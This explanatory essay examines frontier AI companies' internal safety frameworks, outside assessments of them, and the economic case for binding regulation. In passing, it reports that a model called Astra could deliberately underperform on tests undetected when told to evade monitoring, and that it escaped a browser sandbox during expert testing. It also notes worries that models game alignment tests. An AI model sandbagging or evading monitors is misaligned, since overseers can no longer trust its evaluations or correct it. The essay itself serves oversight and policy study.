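# Why governments moved to regulate AI from outside after company safety frameworks were judged inadequate

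## What are internal AI safety frameworks, and who checks them?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. The handful of companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers. Since 2023, most of them have published internal safety frameworks, which set out which dangers they test their models for, which safeguards a worrying result triggers, and who inside the company decides on release. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

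Anthropic published the earliest AI safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025 and that most AI risk management was still voluntary.

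No law required the early frameworks, and legislators, outside experts and some of the companies' own employees came to see them as too weak. California, New York and the European Union now impose legal duties on frontier developers, while the US federal government still works through voluntary agreements. These laws were only partly a response to companies' failure to police themselves. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any framework existed. The laws also built on the frameworks, which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European laws.

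### One threshold, from definition to release

The frameworks follow much the same routine. A developer names the dangers it considers catastrophic and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which a model becomes seriously dangerous. It tests new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer adds safeguards, and then someone decides whether to release the model. The developer can rewrite the framework later. OpenAI's framework is a good example because a model has now gone through the whole process. In the summer of 2026, Astra became the company's first model to reach its top threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI published its reasoning at several stages.

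Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of OpenAI's board may review decisions and ask for reports, and the full board may reverse a decision.

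OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It lists a danger only if it could cause severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, new (nobody could have done the same with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's staff describe how the harm could come about, and the advisory group approves the description. Under these criteria, OpenAI removed persuasion from its original list in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use.

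OpenAI defines two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so applying the definitions takes a good deal of judgment.

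OpenAI's testing starts with automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Experts may then do slower tests by hand. The results go to the advisory group, which bases its decision on all the evidence, not just a score. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available.

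In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate exercise led by human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

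The 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. It gives examples of safeguards for High models, but for a model at the Critical cyber threshold it only requires halting further development until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was still promising a revision, when Astra was already under suspicion.

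Meanwhile, OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet a new set of security controls and let the rest continue. Partly because of a separate security incident that summer, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It delayed a larger training run until 28 August. A significant number of research workloads were still waiting for tougher security when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) appeared. It is debatable whether these steps amounted to halting further development, and the framework leaves that decision to OpenAI.

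OpenAI's framework makes release depend on whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met this standard, and it released the model two days later. It had said that a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions first. Part of the evidence came from attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. An outside reviewer might have weighed this evidence as OpenAI did, but the framework gave no outside reviewer the power to overrule the decision.

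As with other decisions under the framework, the advisory group recommends amendments and leadership decides whether to adopt them. Fortune noted that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that after the April 2025 revision it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable protections. The revision also allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

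Under OpenAI's framework, any employee may report a breach, whichever step it occurs at. OpenAI investigates and, if it finds the report sound, takes "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The framework sets no fixed penalty and does not require OpenAI to tell an outside authority.

From the start, the frameworks were designed so that the same company wrote the rules, judged its own compliance, could change the rules and dealt with violations. OpenAI (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its framework, and in the current version the group still only advises leadership. Anthropic's first policy assigned a company officer to oversee compliance and, according to GovAI, included a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next danger level.

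Anthropic also kept the power to replace that promise, and did so in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

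Other companies have made similar arrangements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve companies' policies have provisions on accountability and on updates, and that eight of the twelve include conditions for halting development. The accountability in these policies is mostly internal to the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that company's April 2026 version, identifies several technical improvements but finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgment.

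### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Governments were involved early, but only lightly. On 21 July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first policy, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A voluntary commitment is a public pledge that is not itself legally binding. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, is the main source for this account. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm look for dangers by attacking their models, giving priority to cybersecurity and biosecurity. They promised to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to share with one another what they learned about safety and about ways around safeguards. They also promised to publish more about what their models could and could not do,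 and to develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, though apparently not text.

The commitments' omissions matter more for what came later. Ee and O'Brien point out that the commitments did not tie test results to release decisions. A company could find a danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking the commitments. The seven companies also did not agree on when a developer should let anyone download a model's weights, a question on which Meta and most of the others differed. The companies stated that they intended the pledges to last until rules on substantially the same issues came into force. At the time, Ee and O'Brien left open whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation.

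The Frontier AI Safety Commitments addressed the point missing from the White House text. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and sixteen companies signed first. The group was wider than the American seven and included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

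The Seoul text called for the rest of the industry to adopt a practice that three companies had begun. It let companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and places the Seoul commitments at a stage where governments set broad goals without immediate legal mandates.

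### Why let companies write the rules?

There were serious arguments for this approach, and one was speed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the White House announcement. Legislatures do not act that quickly. Wildeford cites American environmental review as a warning about how well-meant laws can go wrong. Full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years, and they have held up the clean energy projects that environmentalists want.

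Expertise was another reason to let companies write the first frameworks. In 2023 the harms had mostly not happened, and the techniques for preventing them were about as new as the models. A legislator setting a threshold for cyberattacks would have had to ask the people building the models what to measure. Wildeford argues that trying a practice voluntarily first gives lawmakers evidence that a rule will work and not backfire.

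The companies also wanted room to correct mistakes. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI abandoned what it called a "flawed approach" of checking safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the model with those safeguards in place. It also split up a vague category, "model autonomy", and gave AI self-improvement its own threshold. Both changes look like improvements, and a statute might have kept the older versions in force. But the same freedom let OpenAI drop its ceiling of "medium" risk in the same revision.

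The last argument was that voluntary rules would serve as a draft for binding ones. Anthropic (2026) still describes its aim as risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Wildeford compares the frameworks to early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and regulators later built on them. He adds that voluntary practices can gain legal force without a new statute, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A precaution that most developers have adopted can therefore become the standard for judging a developer that left it out. Still, he did not think pledges would be enough for long, and he expected that they would have to evolve into binding regulation.

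The advocates have been largely right on this last point, since several laws borrowed from the frameworks. Of their arguments, though, this one gives the least support to leaving the frameworks voluntary.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and external oversight

Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules and judge whether they have followed them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, taken by itself, is an example. OpenAI may invite outsiders to test a model or comment on the evidence, but it decides when to ask them and how to use their input.

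Under co-regulation, companies write or apply the detailed rules while a public authority requires, approves or enforces them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI still wrote the text, which describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but a company that writes its rules to satisfy a law has less say over which dangers they cover. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the new document has a section on reporting safety incidents to outsiders, and its risk tiers include "harmful manipulation", which is similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from its own list a year earlier.

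External oversight means that a body the company does not control checks its safety practice. The body can be a government agency or an independent reviewer, and the check need not be required by law. Anthropic, for example, now publishes Risk Reports on its models and plans to have those on its most capable systems reviewed by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party". The reviewer's judgment is independent, but the review exists because of Anthropic's own policy, which Anthropic can amend. In the same policy, Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

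## How strong were the frameworks, and did companies keep their promises?

Outside researchers have scored the pledges and frameworks several times, mostly giving them low marks. The main problem they found was that promises were too vague or hedged to commit a company to anything specific. They found far fewer cases of a company breaking a specific promise. For many promises, they could not tell whether companies had complied because the companies had published too little. These problems are worth separating because stricter wording does not stop a company from breaking a rule, and penalties do little if nobody can check whether it did.

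### Did companies carry out the White House pledges?

Wang, Huang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check of the 2023 pledges, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics. It covers 16 companies: the original seven, eight more that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The White House text was too loose to mark as kept or not kept, so the researchers split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it met. The researchers scored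 16 companies this way, based on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. Weight security was by far the weakest area, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored nothing on it, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about eight of the 15 points available.

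A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate document, so a company that scored zero may still have acted on its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company could have kept the other seven in private. Silence is easiest to excuse on weight security, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some signatories also barely develop their own models and had few weights to protect. The 17% for weight security is therefore good evidence that the public could not confirm the promise was kept, but not that companies were negligent.

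The scores could also be too generous, because the researchers used only companies' own disclosures and left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They did this for fairness, since it let every company control its own score, but a company could earn a point for describing a practice it followed badly. For example, the indicator for whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams is not hard to meet with a written statement alone.

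The average of 54% is best read as a measure of disclosure. About a year and a half after the first companies signed, a member of the public could confirm roughly half of what a typical signatory had promised. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the design of the pledges, because nobody set up a way to monitor them or inform the public. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months. Such reports might also show whether the pledges changed what companies did, which the scores cannot show.

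### What do the frameworks commit companies to?

The safety frameworks are longer and more technical than the White House pledges, so they might be expected to constrain companies more. Stelling, Murray and colleagues tested this on twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had rated frameworks before, and they took their standard from industries that have long managed serious hazards, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

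They divided that standard into 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four areas. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones it has not thought of yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures whether it has exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Companies could earn partial credit on a criterion. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute a specific judgment.

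Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, which is the score a company would get if it matched the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scores 75% for having a risk officer and 0% for internal audit, and another scores the reverse, each averages 37.5% when the two criteria have equal weight, but the peer ceiling is 75%.

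| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap between 18% and 54% is hard to explain by the youth of the field, because every commitment counted in the 54% had already been put in writing by at least one competitor. A single company might still find it hard to adopt them all at once, since some may be expensive and others may conflict with how the company is organised. But "nobody knows how to do this yet" is a weak excuse for omitting a commitment that a rival has made. It is a better excuse for the gap between 54% and 100%, which consists of practices that no company had fully adopted.

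The gap between what companies promise and what a rival has shown to be possible is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier models may need methods that researchers are still developing. Companies can appoint an executive responsible for risk without waiting for those methods, yet the median score for having one was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

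Some weaknesses were common to the whole industry. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. For significant steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Many companies also promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. This leaves outsiders with little to assess until the danger has arrived, though it may be sensible when the technology is changing so quickly.

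These percentages depend heavily on the criteria chosen. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also lead author of the risk management framework from which they derived their criteria. Anyone who thinks nuclear power is a bad model for AI will have little reason to worry about a score of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this new, that scoring involves judgment, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also assessed documents, so a company with careful staff but a thin framework would score badly. They conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own practice than as a means for outsiders to hold companies to account.

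Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, studied a single framework much more closely. They used a method from the study of designed objects, which separates what an object forces people to do from what it only asks or allows them to do. For example, people can't get through a turnstile without a ticket, but they can walk past a sign asking for one. The researchers classified whether the April 2025 text demands, requests, encourages or allows particular actions by OpenAI's leadership, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee.

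The researchers classified nothing in OpenAI's framework as a demand. The framework requests that OpenAI test its models for the three dangers the company tracks. For nuclear and radiological weapons and models that "go rogue", it requests research but no systematic testing. The chief executive, who also controls the resources for this work, can override the advisory group. The researchers classified the board committee's oversight of such decisions as only a request.

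The researchers found that the framework demands nothing, but they define a demand as something nobody can work around, and they observe that the framework is physically "nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary document could meet that definition, however strict its wording, so the finding is less damning than it sounds. They also found that the framework gives low priority to 21 of the 24 categories in a list of AI risks. However, that list includes unfair discrimination and environmental damage, which OpenAI never intended the framework to cover. In the text, OpenAI describes the framework as one part of a larger "safety stack".

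The researchers also write that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm. They base this partly on OpenAI's decision to drop the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. "Allows" would have been fairer, although OpenAI had released its o1 model after rating it medium for biological and chemical weapons and for persuasion.

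The finding about the chief executive is much harder to dismiss because it rests on explicit sentences in the framework rather than on the researchers' choice of categories. It also shows that two reasonable methods can produce very different results for the same company. OpenAI scored higher than any other company on the White House pledges, where the scoring rewarded disclosure, yet it could override every safety recommendation made under its own framework.

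### How do the companies compare in practice?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge what companies do as well as what they write. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts gave nine companies letter grades in six areas, based on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts used public material and the companies' answers to a survey, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect Astra or that summer's security incidents.

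| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

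The industry did worst on existential safety, which is whether a company has a credible plan for keeping extremely capable AI under control. The reviewers credited individual efforts, such as Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and Meta's provisions on loss of control, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They doubted that two favoured techniques, studying a model's internal workings and reading its written reasoning, would be enough, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

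The Index is most useful where its reviewers compared a company's policy with its conduct or traced a rule to its consequences. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. They also criticised the leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause.

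Small differences between the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after the winter 2025 edition, but its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Outsiders also cannot tell how closely the reviewers agreed, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. In this respect the Index is harder to check than the SaferAI assessment. The two also use very different scales. Anthropic's framework came first in both, with 34% from SaferAI and a B- from the Index's reviewers. Anthropic revised its framework between the two assessments, so the comparison is rough, but the ranking seems more reliable than any particular mark.

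The institute has its own view of what should follow from these grades. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough" and that the solution is binding standards for everyone. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan that corporate self-governance is inadequate in itself. The seven reviewers set the grades independently, but they worked from evidence the institute had gathered and indicators it had selected. The grades may still be right, and the specific criticisms come with reasons readers can examine, but an F from this panel should carry less weight than a sentence in a company's own policy.

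The survey partly addresses the problem of relying on public documents, though its answers are still companies' statements about themselves. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the winter 2025 edition.

### What did reviewers see when a company showed them more?

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second *Risk Report*, which argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. On misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and is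 still unknown to the company. It also expects its monitoring and security to stop much of the remaining harm. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had the internal version of the report, which contains material Anthropic withheld from the public. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk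 if there were one.

Their reason for agreeing matters because it holds only while models cannot do much damage. Safety has to be reassessed for each more capable successor, whereas a well-tested safeguard could carry over to the next model, at least in part.

The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This bears on the main objection to the other assessments, that companies may do more for safety than they publish. It is only one case, involving the company that usually ranks first for transparency, and it can't show what other companies' unpublished records contain. But it is a reason not to assume that the missing evidence would favour the companies.

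Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but could not inspect the systems it described. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. A critical review published under these terms is fairly credible, but readers cannot know whether a company with a veto has ever used it to block a review.

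METR had also found fault with Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on AI research done by AI systems and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes by Anthropic. Outside criticism can evidently improve a company's reasoning, as long as the company invites it.

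### Weak, broken or impossible to check

Clear cases of a broken promise are rare, and the best example is a missed deadline. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Future of Life Institute reported that the company still had not published one in the summer of 2026. Anyone can verify this because the promise specified a document and a date. The institute also urged Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework.

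Anthropic disclosed a different kind of lapse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, a classifier that filters dangerous content had an eleven-month gap in its coverage. After discovering the gap, Anthropic judged the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons to be more serious than it had thought. The gap may not have breached Anthropic's policy, but it meant that a safeguard was not working as the company had believed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the same document, discusses other admissions, including that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had gone unmonitored in one instance. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for revealing problems it could have kept quiet. Such disclosures also distort comparisons between companies, because a company that looks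 for and reports its lapses will appear to have more of them than one that doesn't look.

Weak wording is one reason broken promises are hard to find. For example, OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, and its framework is too vague to tell whether that met the requirement to halt development. This vagueness has started to matter legally. As Stelling and colleagues point out, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company with a precise framework could be more exposed to a fine than one that promised to act "as appropriate".

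Even a well-written rule may depend on facts that only the company can see. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR reached this view with access to the private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other internal data, which readers do not have.

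METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the danger under review. But the redactions also leave the public to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR said that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

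More access would not resolve every such dispute. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that plans for outsiders to verify safety claims are getting ahead of the science. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a good result means that the model is safe or that it has learned to do well on the tests.

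## Why would a company fail to hold itself to its own rules?

Clearer wording and fuller disclosure would fix some of the weaknesses reviewers found in the frameworks, but people who favour mandatory rules think even careful and honest managers would still have reasons to relax their own rules when following them becomes expensive. A company that delays a release helps its rivals, while people outside the company bear much of the harm if a model is dangerous. The people who decide whether a model is safe usually profit from its release, and they can rewrite the rules they apply. Some critics also object in principle to private companies deciding how much danger everyone else should face.

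### Who bears the harm?

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The argument from externalities has two premises. The first is that a frontier model could badly hurt people who neither built nor bought it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager of a 2023 white paper, gives examples such as designing chemical weapons and breaking into safety-critical software. It adds that far more people have the resources to misuse such a model than to build one. The second premise is that the developer collects much of the gain from a release but bears only part of the loss if it goes wrong. If both are true, a company that weighs only its own gains and losses will accept more risk than the public would.

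Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the profit. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion, and the release looks worthwhile to its shareholders.

The usual reply is that liability law already deals with this. If courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, companies will treat that harm as a cost of their own, and no regulator has to tell them what to test. This works fairly well when the victim can trace the harm and the company can afford the damages, but it works badly in the example, where the company would be bankrupt after paying a quarter of the bill. It may also fail when a criminal who misused the model shares the blame. Anderljung and colleagues left open whether liability could ever substitute for regulation.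 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting regulation in addition to the existing liability rules, "not either alone", and agrees.

A better reply is that outsiders also receive much of the benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, a rule that delays a useful model also harms people, and they had no more say than the victims of an accident. Legislators should take this seriously when they decide how much delay a rule is worth. It does less to support self-regulation, because companies already have a reason to count many of the benefits, which customers pay for, but earn nothing for preventing a catastrophe.

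### What if a rival does not wait?

Even a company that cared deeply about outsiders would have to think about its competitors. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to keep a safeguard that delays release, such as an extra month of testing. Both would do well if both kept it, since a disaster would hurt the whole industry. But if only one company skips it, that company reaches the market first. The table below shows hypothetical payoffs for this situation, with company A's payoff first in each cell.

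| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to keep a safeguard. If B keeps it, A gets a payoff of 3 for keeping it and 4 for skipping it. If B skips it, A gets 0 for keeping it and 1 for skipping it. A therefore gains 1 by skipping, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept the safeguard. Even companies that aren't reckless can end up in this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

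Suppose a law requires the safeguard, and a regulator detects a violation with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Skipping the safeguard then yields 4 − *pF* if the rival keeps it and 1 − *pF* if the rival doesn't. Keeping it is the better choice in both cases when *pF* is greater than 1. A regulator that catches half of all violations needs a fine above 2, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 10. Both companies then get 3, which is more than they would get without the law, so a company can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone.

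Outsiders see little of what happens inside a company, so in practice *p* may be low. Some of the fines are also small. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. At that rate, it takes the company about eight minutes to bring in $1 million, the most California can fine a company for violating a framework.

Many people inside the industry describe their situation similarly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In a comment published with the statement, one signatory warned that such measures would work only internationally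 and could make things worse if done badly. The game gives a reason why they would need to be international, since a law that covers A but not B protects the public from A's model but leaves A with a payoff of 0.

But the result depends on the payoffs, and there are good reasons to dispute them. A company does better to keep the safeguard, even if no law requires it, when the recruits, customers and investors it would lose by skipping it, plus the damages it expects to pay, are worth more than 1. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top", relies on reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

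This seems plausible for practices that a job applicant can see, but less so for an expensive safeguard that nobody outside the company can check. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that this is a bad trade if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, as he believes they are.

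Repetition may also help. Companies release models every few months, so A can keep the safeguard for as long as B does and stop if B skips it. With these payoffs, a company that skips the safeguard gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 3 every round. Keeping it is the better choice if each company gives the next round at least a third of the weight it gives the present one. That threshold is low, but each company has to be able to see what the other did. Cooperation also breaks down if a company believes that a single large lead would settle the race permanently. A company may well believe that if it expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

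A company that skips the safeguard alone might also gain less than the table assumes. If its payoff were 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrusted it, each company would prefer to keep the safeguard as long as the other did. They would then need reliable information about each other more than they needed fines. It is hard to know which situation the companies are in, and their own accounts deserve some suspicion, because a company that wants to carry on has every reason to say that competition leaves it no choice.

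### Can a company bind itself?

A company could try to escape the dilemma by promising in advance to keep the safeguard. Such a promise works only if breaking or changing it would be worse for the company than keeping it. But the executives who would bear the burden of keeping it can usually amend it, and they feel the most pressure to do so when the safeguard is expensive and the danger is close. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, and no one else has to agree.

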